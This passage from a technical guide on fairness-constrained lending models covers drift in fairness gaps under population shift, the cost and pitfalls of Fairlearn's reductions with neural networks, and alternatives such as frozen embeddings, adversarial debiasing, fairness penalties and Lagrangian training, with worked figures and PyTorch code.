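The checks so far describe the population in the test data. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out, AIF360 and Fairlearn each report on a single moment. A gap between groups can widen later while overall accuracy holds steady.

Some fairness constraints are more likely than others to hold after the population changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where repayment becomes more or less common in a group, but the borrowers who repay and those who default each have the same mix of characteristics as before. The model's true and false positive rates then stay the same, so equalized odds continues to hold. Selection rates change because they depend on how many people repay.

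The bank's postprocessed rule for demographic parity approved 40% of each group. In group B, it had a true positive rate of 68.75% and a false positive rate of 20.8%. If a recession lowers group B's repayment rate from 40% to 30%, the same rule selects

0.3 × 68.75% + 0.7 × 20.8% = 35.2%

of group B, and a gap of almost 5 points opens without any change to the rule. If group A's repayment rate also falls by 10 points, its selection rate drops to 34.2% and most of the gap closes again. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a useful classifier can keep exact demographic parity through such a change only if the shifts in the two groups happen to offset each other.

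In their synthetic tests, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every level of change, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also proposed a repair that needs no new outcome data. It estimates each group's new repayment rate from the features of recent applicants, corrects the scores and chooses new cutoffs. On a version of Adult with altered base rates, this cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the new cutoffs. In the synthetic data, choosing new cutoffs without correcting the scores left a parity gap of 0.023, compared with 0.020 for the full method. Both approaches raised the equalized odds gap from about 0.03 to 0.15.

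*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports the same pattern for methods that remove group information from a model's internal representation. As the groups' base rates moved apart, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 for methods aimed at parity, while methods aimed at equalized odds kept their gap at 0.05 or less. Both studies changed the base rates artificially and held everything else fixed, and theory guarantees this result under those conditions. In a real recession, the characteristics of reliable borrowers may also change, and the guarantee for equalized odds would then no longer apply.

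In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) trained models on census income data from California, using methods that included Agarwal and colleagues' reduction and a postprocessing method, and tracked the models' overall selection rate in 11 other states. Under exact parity, every group would have the same selection rate, so the overall rate would not depend on a state's racial mix. With both methods, the overall rate fell as the share of White residents rose, and it dropped below its target in states where that share was high. States also differ in other ways, so this decline does not measure the parity gap directly, but it shows that meeting a constraint in one state did not keep the model's behavior the same in others. Taturyan and colleagues' own method, which mixes models trained for different population mixes, stayed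 closest to the target. On the Adult dataset, it lost more accuracy than the alternatives to reach low disparity under demographic parity.

Fairness gaps can change even when the model's outputs don't. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined property valuations in Chicago and its suburbs. In the southern suburbs, a measure of how assessments vary with price changed by nearly a fifth within one cycle because the market moved while assessed values stayed the same. An audit of the same algorithm would have found a large gain in fairness in Chicago in 2021 and none in the suburbs in the next two years.

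The bank should therefore repeat its checks on a schedule, and it can automate part of the work. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps between patient groups in clinical risk models. CUSUM adds up the deviations from the expected gap and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A low limit catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. The paper presents this as a first probe, not a validated tool.

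A lender can measure selection rates immediately if it is allowed to record applicants' groups. Measuring true positive rates takes much longer because the lender has to wait for loans to be repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A constraint on true positive rates is therefore harder to monitor than one on selection rates, even though it holds up better when repayment rates change.

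## Why reductions fit badly with gradient-based training

The examples so far used models that train quickly and make some errors on their own training data. A neural network may train slowly and make no such errors. Suppose the bank wants to use the text of loan applications, and fine-tuning a language model on that text takes eight hours on one GPU. This training is gradient-based. It goes through the data in small batches, and after each batch it uses the gradient, or slope, of the loss to move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the data is an epoch.

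A reduction can wrap a neural network that has the right `fit` and `predict` methods, and Agarwal and colleagues name neural networks among the models their method covers. But every round of the reduction trains a new network to completion.

### The cost of retraining

A round of `ExponentiatedGradient` can train a model at three points. In an older copy of Fairlearn's source code, `best_h` trains a model for the current multipliers. `eval_gap` then checks whether another model would do better against the average multipliers. From the second round on, `solve_linprog` adds a similar check for the linear program's solution. If each step trains one network, 50 rounds take 149 training runs. The actual total, recorded in `n_oracle_calls_`, can be higher or lower. It was 29 in AIF360's demonstration on the Adult data.

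| Method | Training runs | GPU-hours | Days on one GPU | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1 | 8 | 0.3 | $24 |
| Grid search, 10 points | 10 | 80 | 3.3 | $240 |
| Exponentiated gradient, as on Adult | 29 | 232 | 9.7 | $696 |
| Exponentiated gradient, 50 rounds | 149 | 1,192 | 49.7 | $3,576 |

A single run may be feasible, but the bank also has to choose hyperparameters. The earlier search over five values with five folds would need 725 training runs, or up to 5,800 GPU-hours. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page lists slow convergence and the heavy computation of repeated retraining among the method's limitations.

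Extra GPUs can speed up each training run, but the rounds must run in order because each depends on the violations measured in the previous one. The points in a grid search are independent, so ten GPUs could finish all of them in eight hours. The bank would have to arrange this itself, since an older version of Fairlearn's grid search code trains the models one after another.

Much of this work is repeated because Fairlearn starts each round from an unfitted `clone` of the original estimator. The weights often change little between rounds, so it would be natural to continue training the previous network instead. `ExponentiatedGradient` used to copy estimators with `pickle`, which preserves an object's contents, according to a changelog entry reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that tracks Python packages. If the bank fine-tunes the network before handing it over, `clone` discards the fine-tuning,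 and each round starts from the weights a new estimator loads, such as the public pretrained ones.

The optimizer's state disappears too, including its running averages of past gradients and its position in the learning-rate schedule. Scikit-learn's `warm_start` option doesn't help, because it continues from an earlier `fit` on the same object and each clone is a new object.

The theory requires only the best model for a given set of weights, however the learner finds it, so the bank could write an estimator whose `fit` method loads the latest network from disk instead of starting afresh. The estimator should probably reset the optimizer's saved state, because the gradient averages in it come from the previous round's labels and weights. But if the network already fits the training labels almost perfectly, its loss is close to zero, and new weights on the same labels barely change the network.

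The finished classifier is a collection of networks. A network with 110 million parameters takes about 440 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 29 of them would take nearly 13 gigabytes. In the older source code, `predict` runs every stored network on every applicant, including networks with a probability of zero, then combines the answers. Drawing one network first would require only one evaluation per applicant.

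The mixture can be small. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* reduces its randomized classifier to at most one more network than the number of constraints. Demographic parity with two groups has four constraints, so five networks are enough. The bank can delete the networks that have zero probability before deployment if it writes its own prediction loop.

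### Networks that memorize their training labels

A large network is often overparameterized, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every label in its training data, including the exceptions. Suppose the bank's network classifies all 200 past borrowers correctly, but on new applicants its true positive rates are 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

On the training data, both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, so the network satisfies equalized odds and the multipliers have no violation to correct. The reduction returns a network like the one it started with, and the 20-point gap among new applicants remains.

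Fairlearn may also run for the maximum number of rounds. The default stopping threshold, `nu`, is proportional to the standard error of the first model's error rate, so it is zero if that model makes no errors. The loop then can't stop early, because the gap must be strictly below the threshold and can't be negative. With at least two training runs in each of 50 rounds, the bank would use 800 GPU-hours or more. Afterwards `best_gap_` could be zero, which looks like perfect convergence. Setting `nu` to a small positive number, such as 0.001, lets the run stop earlier.

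Demographic parity behaves differently, because a network that reproduces the recorded outcomes selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so the multipliers rise. At first this changes only the weights, so a network that fits every label still makes the same decisions. Once the multipliers pass ±0.5, labels flip as they did at ±0.6 in the earlier example, and everyone in group A is labeled "refuse" and everyone in group B "approve". The network can fit these labels by learning to recognize the group.

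To equalize selection rates on the training data, the reduction uses the first network with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 1/6. The table assumes that the second network can also recognize the group among new applicants.

| | First network | Second network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates in training, A / B | 60% / 40% | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% |
| Error rate in training | 0% | 60% | 10% |
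| Selection rates on new applicants, A / B | 56% / 30% | 0% / 100% | 46.7% / 41.7% |
| Error rate on new applicants | 21% | 60% | 27.5% |

This result is optimal on the training data, because even a model that could predict every outcome correctly would have to get 10% of cases wrong to reach parity in this population. Among new applicants, a gap of 5 points remains, and for one applicant in six the decision depends on group membership alone.

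In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested whether fairness achieved in training carries over to new data. They added fairness penalties to the training loss rather than using a reduction, but both approaches rely on disparities measured during training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using about 179,000 images for training and 45,000 for validation. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The table shows the gap in AUC between men and women in percentage points, averaged over the five conditions.

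| Penalty | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equal loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalized odds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Disparate impact | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |

The ordinary network already had almost no gap on the training images, so the penalties had little to correct. Two of the three penalties made the test gap larger, but this could be noise, because the test set had only 234 images and every gap on the much larger validation set was about one point or less. When Cherepanova and colleagues applied the penalties to the validation images instead of the training images, the test gaps were still between 5.4 and 9.1 points, though these gaps are just as uncertain.

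Their face recognition experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a network to separate women's faces by a wider margin because it recognized women less accurately than men. On new photos of people from the training set, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On 9,177 photos of 1,000 people who were not in the training set, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points.

Even an improvement that holds on new data can widen gaps between other groups. The equal-loss penalty reduced the gap between men and women for one lung condition from 8.8 to 1.6 points, but the differences between age groups grew. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that a network's flexible decision boundary makes such side effects more likely.

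Later results are mixed. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compared training and test disparities for neural networks on the COMPAS data, with gender as the sensitive feature. The gap between them varied by method and was largest with few training examples. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this problem by limiting fairness training to a network's final layer.

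Two papers provide counterexamples. *Equal Improvability* (2022) trained a five-layer network with 200 neurons per layer on German credit data, far more capacity than that data set needs. Its fairness constraint, which concerns how easily rejected people could earn approval, held on both training and test data. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) used a two-layer network with 201 hidden units on COMPAS. Its randomized classifier equalized true positive rates between African-American and Caucasian defendants on the training data and considerably narrowed the gap on the test data.

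Overparameterization therefore doesn't guarantee failure. The bank should check the network's training error, because if it is close to zero, the training disparity that the toolkit reports is almost useless for predicting the disparity among new applicants.

### Why sample weights lose their force

A reduction controls its learner through the labels and weights it gives the training examples. An ordinary logistic regression has to make some errors, and the weights determine which ones. The weights may stop mattering in a network that can fit all its labels, because there are no training errors left to trade off.

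The weights still affect how training proceeds. For a correctly classified example with a large margin m, meaning a score well on the right side of the boundary, the weighted log loss is approximately

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 4 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 4, or about 1.4. Log loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed shift of 1.4 matters less and less.

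Suppose reliable borrowers have a feature value of +1 and defaulters have −1. The model's score is s times the distance from its boundary, and reliable borrowers are weighted w times as heavily as defaulters. The loss is lowest when the boundary is at about −ln(w) ÷ (2s). With a weight of 4, this is −0.14 when s is 5 and −0.014 when s is 50. As training increases s, the boundary moves back toward the midpoint, where it would be without weights.

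Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights lose their effect in realistic networks, as they do in theory in linear ones. Training a linear network approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on where the data points are. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images for 1,000 epochs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early on, but it faded, and by the end there was no clear relationship between the weights and the share of test images classified as dogs.

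Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on the label of 82% of test images on average, when a majority vote over nine random starts decided each weighting's label. Networks that differed only in their random start agreed on 78%. The vote removes some randomness, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but even extreme weights clearly did not produce a separate set of decisions. Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of weighting fade when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases.

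If each round starts from a different random network, the violations can change because of the starting weights rather than the multipliers. Fixing the seed in the estimator's settings reduces this noise, since `clone` copies the seed.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, also helped, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on L2, since the regularization strength then determines how much effect a 4:1 weight has. A reduction can raise its multipliers if the response is too weak. In an unregularized network, though, raising them may have no effect until the labels flip, and then a very large one.

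Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal explanation, based on the same preference for wide margins, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still affect how well a network generalizes if training stops after a limited number of steps. The bank could therefore stop training early or regularize more strongly, but it would have to tune either setting with the fairness constraint in place.

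Relabeling examples keeps more of its effect under gradient-based training than reweighting them does. When Cherepanova and colleagues randomly swapped the identity labels on 30% of the men's training photos, the gap between men and women in face recognition fell from 4.6 to 3 points. In the X-ray experiment, randomly flipping labels had erratic effects and lowered accuracy for both sexes.

### Group rates in small batches

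A fairness constraint applies to the whole data set, but each training step uses only one batch. This makes it harder to avoid repeated training by updating the multipliers during a single run.

Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data and 20% of its members repaid. Reliable borrowers from this group are then 1% of all examples. The chance that a random batch of 64 contains none of them is

0.99⁶⁴ = 53%

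The group's true positive rate is undefined in those batches. Another 34% of batches contain exactly one such borrower, so the measured rate is either 0% or 100%. The bank would need batches of about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the true rate is 60%, estimating it with a standard error of 5 points takes about 96 of these borrowers, which requires a batch of about 9,600.

A penalty on the absolute gap also has a problem with random differences between groups, which don't cancel out across batches. If a model selects half of each group overall, the true gap is zero, but in batches with 32 people from each of two groups, the absolute gap averages about 10 percentage points. The penalty therefore penalizes random variation, which training can reduce by giving everyone similar scores.

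Using a multiplier times the signed gap avoids this bias if the rate is smooth. Positive and negative errors in the gap cancel over many batches, so the gradient is right on average. The remaining problem is noise, which larger batches or running averages can reduce.

A reduction avoids these estimates because it computes its weights from the whole data set before training and measures violations afterwards, but it still has a milder version of the problem. Under true positive rate parity, multipliers of −0.02 for the small group and +0.02 for the rest of the data would triple the weight of the small group's reliable borrowers. Half of all batches contain none of these borrowers, and the others may contain one or two, so the training steps become uneven.

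*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent algorithms for training under constraints. Most assume that the constraint can be computed exactly, and only three allow inequality constraints estimated from samples. None has a convergence guarantee for the general neural network case, where both the loss and the constraints can be irregular functions of the parameters. The lack of a guarantee does not prove that such training must fail.

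### Rates without a gradient

Selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are calculated from decisions, so they change only when someone's score crosses the cutoff. If the cutoff is 50%, raising an applicant's estimated chance of repayment from 48% to 49% changes none of them. The gradient of such a rate is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. For this reason, Kliachkin and colleagues consider gradient-based methods unsuitable for constraints on these rates, and constrain each group's loss instead.

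A reduction measures the selection rate without differentiating it, then changes the labels and weights of the training examples. To put the constraint into the network's own loss, the bank needs a smooth substitute for the rate, the simplest being a group's average score. Suppose group A has 60 people who score 55% and 40 who score 5%, while group B has 30 who score 70% and 70 who score 20%. The average score is 35% in both groups, but a cutoff of 50% selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

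A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, can follow the cutoff more closely. It replaces each decision with

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score − 0.5) ÷ τ))

where τ (tau) sets the width of the curve. The last column below shows the slope at a score of 20%, which determines how strongly training can move those applicants.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap | Slope at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 35% | 35% | 0 points | 1 |
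| Sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | 37.8% | 29.7% | 8 points | 0.45 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.01 | 59.6% | 30% | 29.6 points | About 10⁻¹¹ |
| Actual selection rate | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0 |

A narrow sigmoid measures the gap accurately but gives almost no gradient except near the cutoff. Widening it makes the gradient useful, but the quantity it measures can then differ greatly from the real rate.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that models trained with many published methods can satisfy the smooth constraint and still be surprisingly unfair. Two recent papers use this mismatch to motivate their own methods. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* argues that it lowers performance and makes convergence less stable. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) gives it as one reason that fairness methods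 applied during training cannot guarantee that their constraints are met.

When Cherepanova and colleagues applied their penalties directly to the validation images in the X-ray experiment, the AUC gap on those images rose from 0.7 to between 0.8 and 1.0 points. Overfitting can't explain this increase, because the penalties were applied to the same images. Cherepanova and colleagues concluded that the penalties were bad proxies for the AUC gap, although the changes were small.

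### What the toolkits have not built

A thresholded rate has no useful gradient, and once a network has memorized its training labels, they can't be used to estimate the gap among new applicants. Software can't fix either problem, but better engineering could remove much of the remaining difficulty. For example, Fairlearn could let each round start from the previous network and run only the networks it needs for a prediction.

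The bank could also measure violations on held-out data. The reduction's `fit` method currently uses one set of examples both to train the models and to set the multipliers. With a second set, the multipliers could respond to a gap that memorization hides in the training data. The network could still overfit the second set over many rounds, so the bank would need a third for its final test.

Fairlearn removed one practical obstacle in version 0.13.0, when `ExponentiatedGradient` and `ThresholdOptimizer` began accepting four-dimensional arrays. Collections of color images are usually stored this way, with dimensions for the image, height, width and color channel, so the bank no longer has to flatten each image into a row. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* release notes list no changes specifically for neural networks. AIF360's reduction reads the groups from named columns of a data frame, which an image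 array doesn't have.

Fairlearn's developers expect the mitigation methods to work on image or text data based on the interface, but they state in their FAQ that they have "not (yet) looked at" such data. The bank's wrapper would also have to apply the sample weights inside the network's loss and return decisions of 0 or 1, since many networks return raw scores.

Fairlearn's metrics work with any kind of data, and `ThresholdOptimizer` avoids the retraining cost because the bank can keep its one fine-tuned network.

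## Training a neural network under a fairness constraint

A bank with a fine-tuned language model can reduce disparities without repeatedly retraining the whole network. The approach that takes the least compute uses the network's output and leaves the network unchanged. Other methods train the network once under a changed objective. They need gradients, so most are built on PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two main neural network libraries.

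### Keeping the network frozen

The bank can treat its fine-tuned network as a fixed preprocessing step. It runs each application through the network once, saves the values from the last hidden layer, and trains a small model on those values instead of the text. If the layer has 768 values, 20,000 applications make a table of about 61 megabytes. A reduction then retrains only the small model:

```python
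from fairlearn.reductions import (ExponentiatedGradient,
                                  TruePositiveRateParity)

emb_val = encode(texts_val)   # the bank's own function: frozen network
head = ExponentiatedGradient(
    LogisticRegression(C=0.1, max_iter=1000),
    TruePositiveRateParity(difference_bound=0.02))
head.fit(emb_val, y_val, sensitive_features=A_val)
```

If fitting one logistic regression takes two seconds, 149 fits take about five minutes, while retraining the network 149 times would take 1,192 GPU-hours. A mixture of 29 logistic regressions contains about 22,000 numbers, while 29 copies of the network would take up nearly 13 gigabytes.

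This step must use applications the network did not train on, because memorization could hide the gap in true positive rates. A logistic regression with 768 inputs can also memorize a small held-out set, so the bank should regularize the regression and keep a third set for the final test.

Unlike a change of thresholds, a new last layer can change how applicants rank within a group, for example by giving more weight to the saved values that predict repayment in group B. But it cannot recover information that the earlier layers discarded. If the saved values are the same for a reliable borrower and a defaulter, every model trained on them will treat the two alike. To check for this, the bank can train an unconstrained model on the saved values for group B alone. If that model ranks group B's applicants no better than the original network does, a new last layer is unlikely to help, and the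 bank has to change the network or collect better data.

### Adversarial training

The adversarial methods in both toolkits follow *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). These methods train two networks at once, a predictor and an adversary. In lending, for example, the predictor estimates whether an applicant will repay, and the adversary estimates the applicant's group from the predictor's score. Training adjusts the predictor so that its scores reveal less about the group.

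For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so the score helps it only if the score contains information about the group that the outcome does not. For true positive rate parity, the adversary trains only on people who repaid.

Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's parameters. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to g. Zhang and colleagues move them opposite to

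g − proj_h(g) − α × h

where proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting it removes any effect that improving the predictions would have on the adversary's loss. The last term then raises the adversary's loss, and α (alpha) sets how strongly.

Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with g = (3, 4), h = (2, 0), α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The projection of g onto h is (3, 0). The table shows the approximate change in each loss after one step.

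| Step opposite to | Predictor's loss | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|
| g | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| g − α × h | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| g − proj_h(g) − α × h | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Without the projection, the step still makes the group easier to predict, even though the α term works against this.

A larger α favors fairness over accuracy. It resembles a Lagrange multiplier, but the user sets it in advance and it does not adjust to measured violations. Zhang and colleagues found that with a fixed α, training got stuck in poor solutions that were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They therefore increased α with the square root of the number of steps and reduced the learning rate faster than α grew, so that their product approached zero.

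In theory, the method can make the scores independent of the group, which would equalize selection rates at every cutoff. This requires an adversary that makes the best possible prediction from the score and still does no better than guessing from the groups' sizes. The proof also assumes that both networks converge and that the adversary's loss function has a mathematically convenient shape, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is not true of most neural networks. With two equally large groups, guessing gives a log loss of 0.69. If the adversary has that loss, the scores may contain no information about the group, or the adversary may be badly trained, so the bank still has to measure each group's selection rate.

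If group membership is one of the predictor's inputs, the predictor can learn to use it to correct for the group's influence on other inputs. In a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training gave group membership a weight of +0.7. Adversarial training changed the weight to −0.6, which canceled the group's influence on the other input. A lender that isn't allowed to consider group membership should leave it out of the inputs.

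Zhang and colleagues tested equalized odds on the Adult census data, with these results for 16,281 people:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| True positive rate, women / men | 55.1% / 63.3% | 55.4% / 56.5% |
| False positive rate, women / men | 2.5% / 9.2% | 6.5% / 7.0% |

Almost all of the reduction in the true positive rate gap came from leveling down, with the model correctly identifying 222 fewer high-earning men and only two more high-earning women. The remaining gaps were not statistically significant, but the test set had only 590 high-earning women, so the 95% margin of error on the true positive rate gap is about 4 percentage points. The predictor was a logistic regression, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep networks.

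### The adversarial methods in the toolkits

Fairlearn's `AdversarialFairnessClassifier` works with PyTorch or TensorFlow, though its option for choosing a GPU works only with PyTorch. AIF360's version uses TensorFlow and builds its own network with one hidden layer, so the bank could not use it to train its language model. According to Fairlearn's reference page, the Fairlearn class never discards the parameters of a network that the user passes in. The bank would therefore keep its fine-tuning, which it would lose with the reduction. The class supports demographic parity and equalized odds. By default, it trains for one epoch with an α of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001.

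These defaults do not work well in Fairlearn's own example, *Basics & Model Specification of AdversarialFairness*. It trains a network with one hidden layer on the Adult data, using mostly default settings and demographic parity as the constraint. The resulting selection rates are 0.979 for women and 0.485 for men.

In these figures, which seem to favor women, "selected" means "predicted to have a low income", because the code takes its positive label from the first record in the data, a person who earned $50,000 or less. The reported accuracy of 90.6% for women confirms this, because only about 11% of women in the data earn more than $50,000. The model predicted high incomes for 2.1% of women and 51.5% of men.

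Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* improves on this with a larger hidden layer, an α that grows during training, a shrinking learning rate and early stopping. On test data, the tuned model has a selection rate gap of 0.033 and an accuracy of 80.6%. But predicting a low income for everyone would have no gap and an accuracy of about 76%, less than five percentage points below the tuned model.

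The model is also close to predicting a low income for everyone. It predicts a high income for 9% of people, although about 24% have one, and finds only about 28% of the high earners. The predicted high-income rates are 6.8% for women and 10.2% for men. The difference is small, but the ratio is 0.67, so a bank that cared about the ratio would not accept this model.

The result is also unstable. An older version of Fairlearn's user guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, used nearly the same setup and reported a gap of 12.7 points in favor of women, with an accuracy of 80.1%. The model predicted high incomes for about 26% of women and 13% of men. In the newer run, the gap was only 0.35 points at the last check before training stopped, about a tenth of the gap on test data.

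Fairlearn's developers describe adversarial training as inherently difficult and single out mode collapse, in which the predictor gives nearly everyone the same answer. They recommend training slowly and frequently checking accuracy, disparity and the overall selection rate. They also tell users not to put an activation function on the network's final layer. The network in the tuned example ends in a sigmoid activation, so the bank should not copy it unchanged.

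### Adding a fairness penalty to the loss

A penalty is simpler than an adversary because it needs no second network. The bank adds a measure of disparity to the ordinary loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, provide such penalties in a PyTorch package of the same name. One type measures each group's relative distance from the overall rate:

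violation = |group's rate ÷ overall rate − 1|

With the bank's original selection rates of 56% and 30% and an overall rate of 43%, the violation would be 0.30 for both groups. Because decisions have no useful gradient, fairret uses average scores instead of selection rates. The calibrated scores from the postprocessing example average 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so both violations are 0.20. The package can combine the violations by taking their norm or a smooth version of their maximum.

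The second type, a projection, finds the closest set of scores that would satisfy the constraint at each training step and penalizes the distance to them. The first type pushes all the scores in a group up or down about equally, while the projection mainly lowers the high scores in a group that is above the overall rate and raises the low scores in a group that is below it. Finding the closest fair scores exactly would be slow, but Buyl and colleagues found that 10 optimization steps were enough.

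A penalty can use any disparity measure that has a gradient, so fairret can also target predictive parity, which the reductions cannot enforce. Buyl and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on four tabular data sets, with 10 random seeds per experiment. For demographic parity and true positive rate parity, their penalties reduced violations with little loss of ranking accuracy, and the projections did best. But no method worked well for predictive parity, and the projection often made both fairness and accuracy worse. Overfitting explains part of this, since the smooth-maximum penalty worked more consistently on training data.

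Training required large batches because, on a test set of 39,133 people, the average penalty came close to its full-data value only with batches of about 1,024 or more. Buyl and colleagues used 4,096 to be safe. They also left out the penalty for the first 20 of 100 epochs so that the network could learn something before they constrained it.

The package can handle several sensitive features at once, but it treats each one separately, so a model could incur little penalty for race or sex while disadvantaging Black women. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues) addresses this by penalizing the mutual information between the prediction and the combination of all sensitive features. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. For the bank's original decisions, it is about 0.035. Halving the 26-point gap would reduce it to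 about a quarter of that, so the penalty weakens quickly as the groups approach parity.

Monnier and colleagues tested their method on eight combinations of race, sex and relationship status in the Adult data set, and on celebrity photos from CelebA. They report less bias with modest losses of accuracy, averaged over five random seeds. Their method needs batches that represent every group, which is hard in CelebA because one of its four groups has hundreds of times as many photos as another.

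With any of these penalties, the bank can choose λ but not the gap itself. To get the gap of at most five points that it wants, it has to train several networks with different values of λ.

### Updating the multipliers during training

Constrained training lets the bank set the tolerance directly. It uses the same Lagrangian as the reduction, but updates the multiplier λ after each batch instead of after each completed training run.

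Suppose the bank requires each group's selection rate to be within 5 points of the overall rate. Group A is 13 points above it, so the excess is c = 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08. If λ is 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.1, one update is

λ = max(0, 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.08) = 0.508

parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of (prediction loss + 0.508 × c)

With 20,000 applications in batches of 1,000, a three-epoch training run updates λ 60 times, while the reduction would update it at most once.

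The second line needs a gradient, and a selection rate has none that is useful. In 2019, Andrew Cotter and his coauthors proposed the proxy-Lagrangian method, which uses two versions of the constraint. The multiplier responds to the real rate, which the method only has to measure. The network's parameters respond to a smooth substitute, or proxy. In PyTorch, a simple version for one batch looks like this:

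```python
# x: inputs, y: outcomes, in_A: True for members of group A
score = torch.sigmoid(net(x)).squeeze(1)
approved = (score > 0.5).float()
real_gap = approved[in_A].mean() - approved[~in_A].mean()
smooth_gap = score[in_A].mean() - score[~in_A].mean()

lam = max(0.0, lam + 0.1 * (real_gap.item() - 0.05))
loss = binary_cross_entropy(score, y) + lam * smooth_gap

optimizer.zero_grad()
loss.backward()
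optimizer.step()
```

This code limits the gap in one direction, so the bank would need a second multiplier for the other. In the earlier example, both groups had an average score of 35%, but a cutoff of 50% selected 60% of group A and 30% of group B. A method that used only average scores would find no violation. This code measures the gap in selection rates, so λ rises by 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.025 per batch. Each step then pushes group A's scores down and group B's up, until the gap in selection rates is below the tolerance and λ starts to fall.

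Changing λ during training does not guarantee that the network converges. *Position* (2025) shows this with a small problem whose best solution lies between two extremes. A fixed penalty reaches only the extremes, for the same reason that no single multiplier gave the bank a model between its original one and the second one. Plain updates of λ oscillate without converging, but the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation, converges.

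Oscillation matters less if the bank accepts a randomized classifier. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* saves the network's parameters at many points during training and randomly picks one of the saved versions for each prediction. This produces a mixture like the reduction's, but with only one training run. In the paper's experiment on the COMPAS data, two saved versions were enough.

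Two PyTorch libraries provide updates of this kind. *Cooper* (2025) implements several Lagrangian methods and works with PyTorch's existing optimizers. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.train*, present a second library, which is still in development. In it, `step()` updates the network and `dual_step()` updates the multipliers. One of its algorithms, SSL-ALM, moves the parameters w opposite to

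gradient of loss + (λ + ρ × c) × gradient of c + μ × (w − z)

The ρ (rho) term comes from the augmented Lagrangian. With ρ = 1, the constraint's gradient has a weight of 0.508 + 0.08 = 0.588 in the bank example. The last term keeps the parameters near z, their running average, which reduces oscillation. The algorithm measures c and its gradient on separate random samples so their errors are unrelated and don't bias the product.

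Another algorithm in the library, the switching subgradient method, uses no multipliers. If the batch satisfies the constraint within a tolerance, the algorithm takes a step to reduce the prediction loss. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce the violation.

Every batch has to contain members of each group. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) recommends drawing equal numbers from two groups, which keeps the gradient of the difference between their averages unbiased. But the bank should not use the same balanced batch for the prediction loss without correcting for the equal sampling. If group B made up 5% of the data and half of each batch, each of its members would count 19 times as much as a member of group A.

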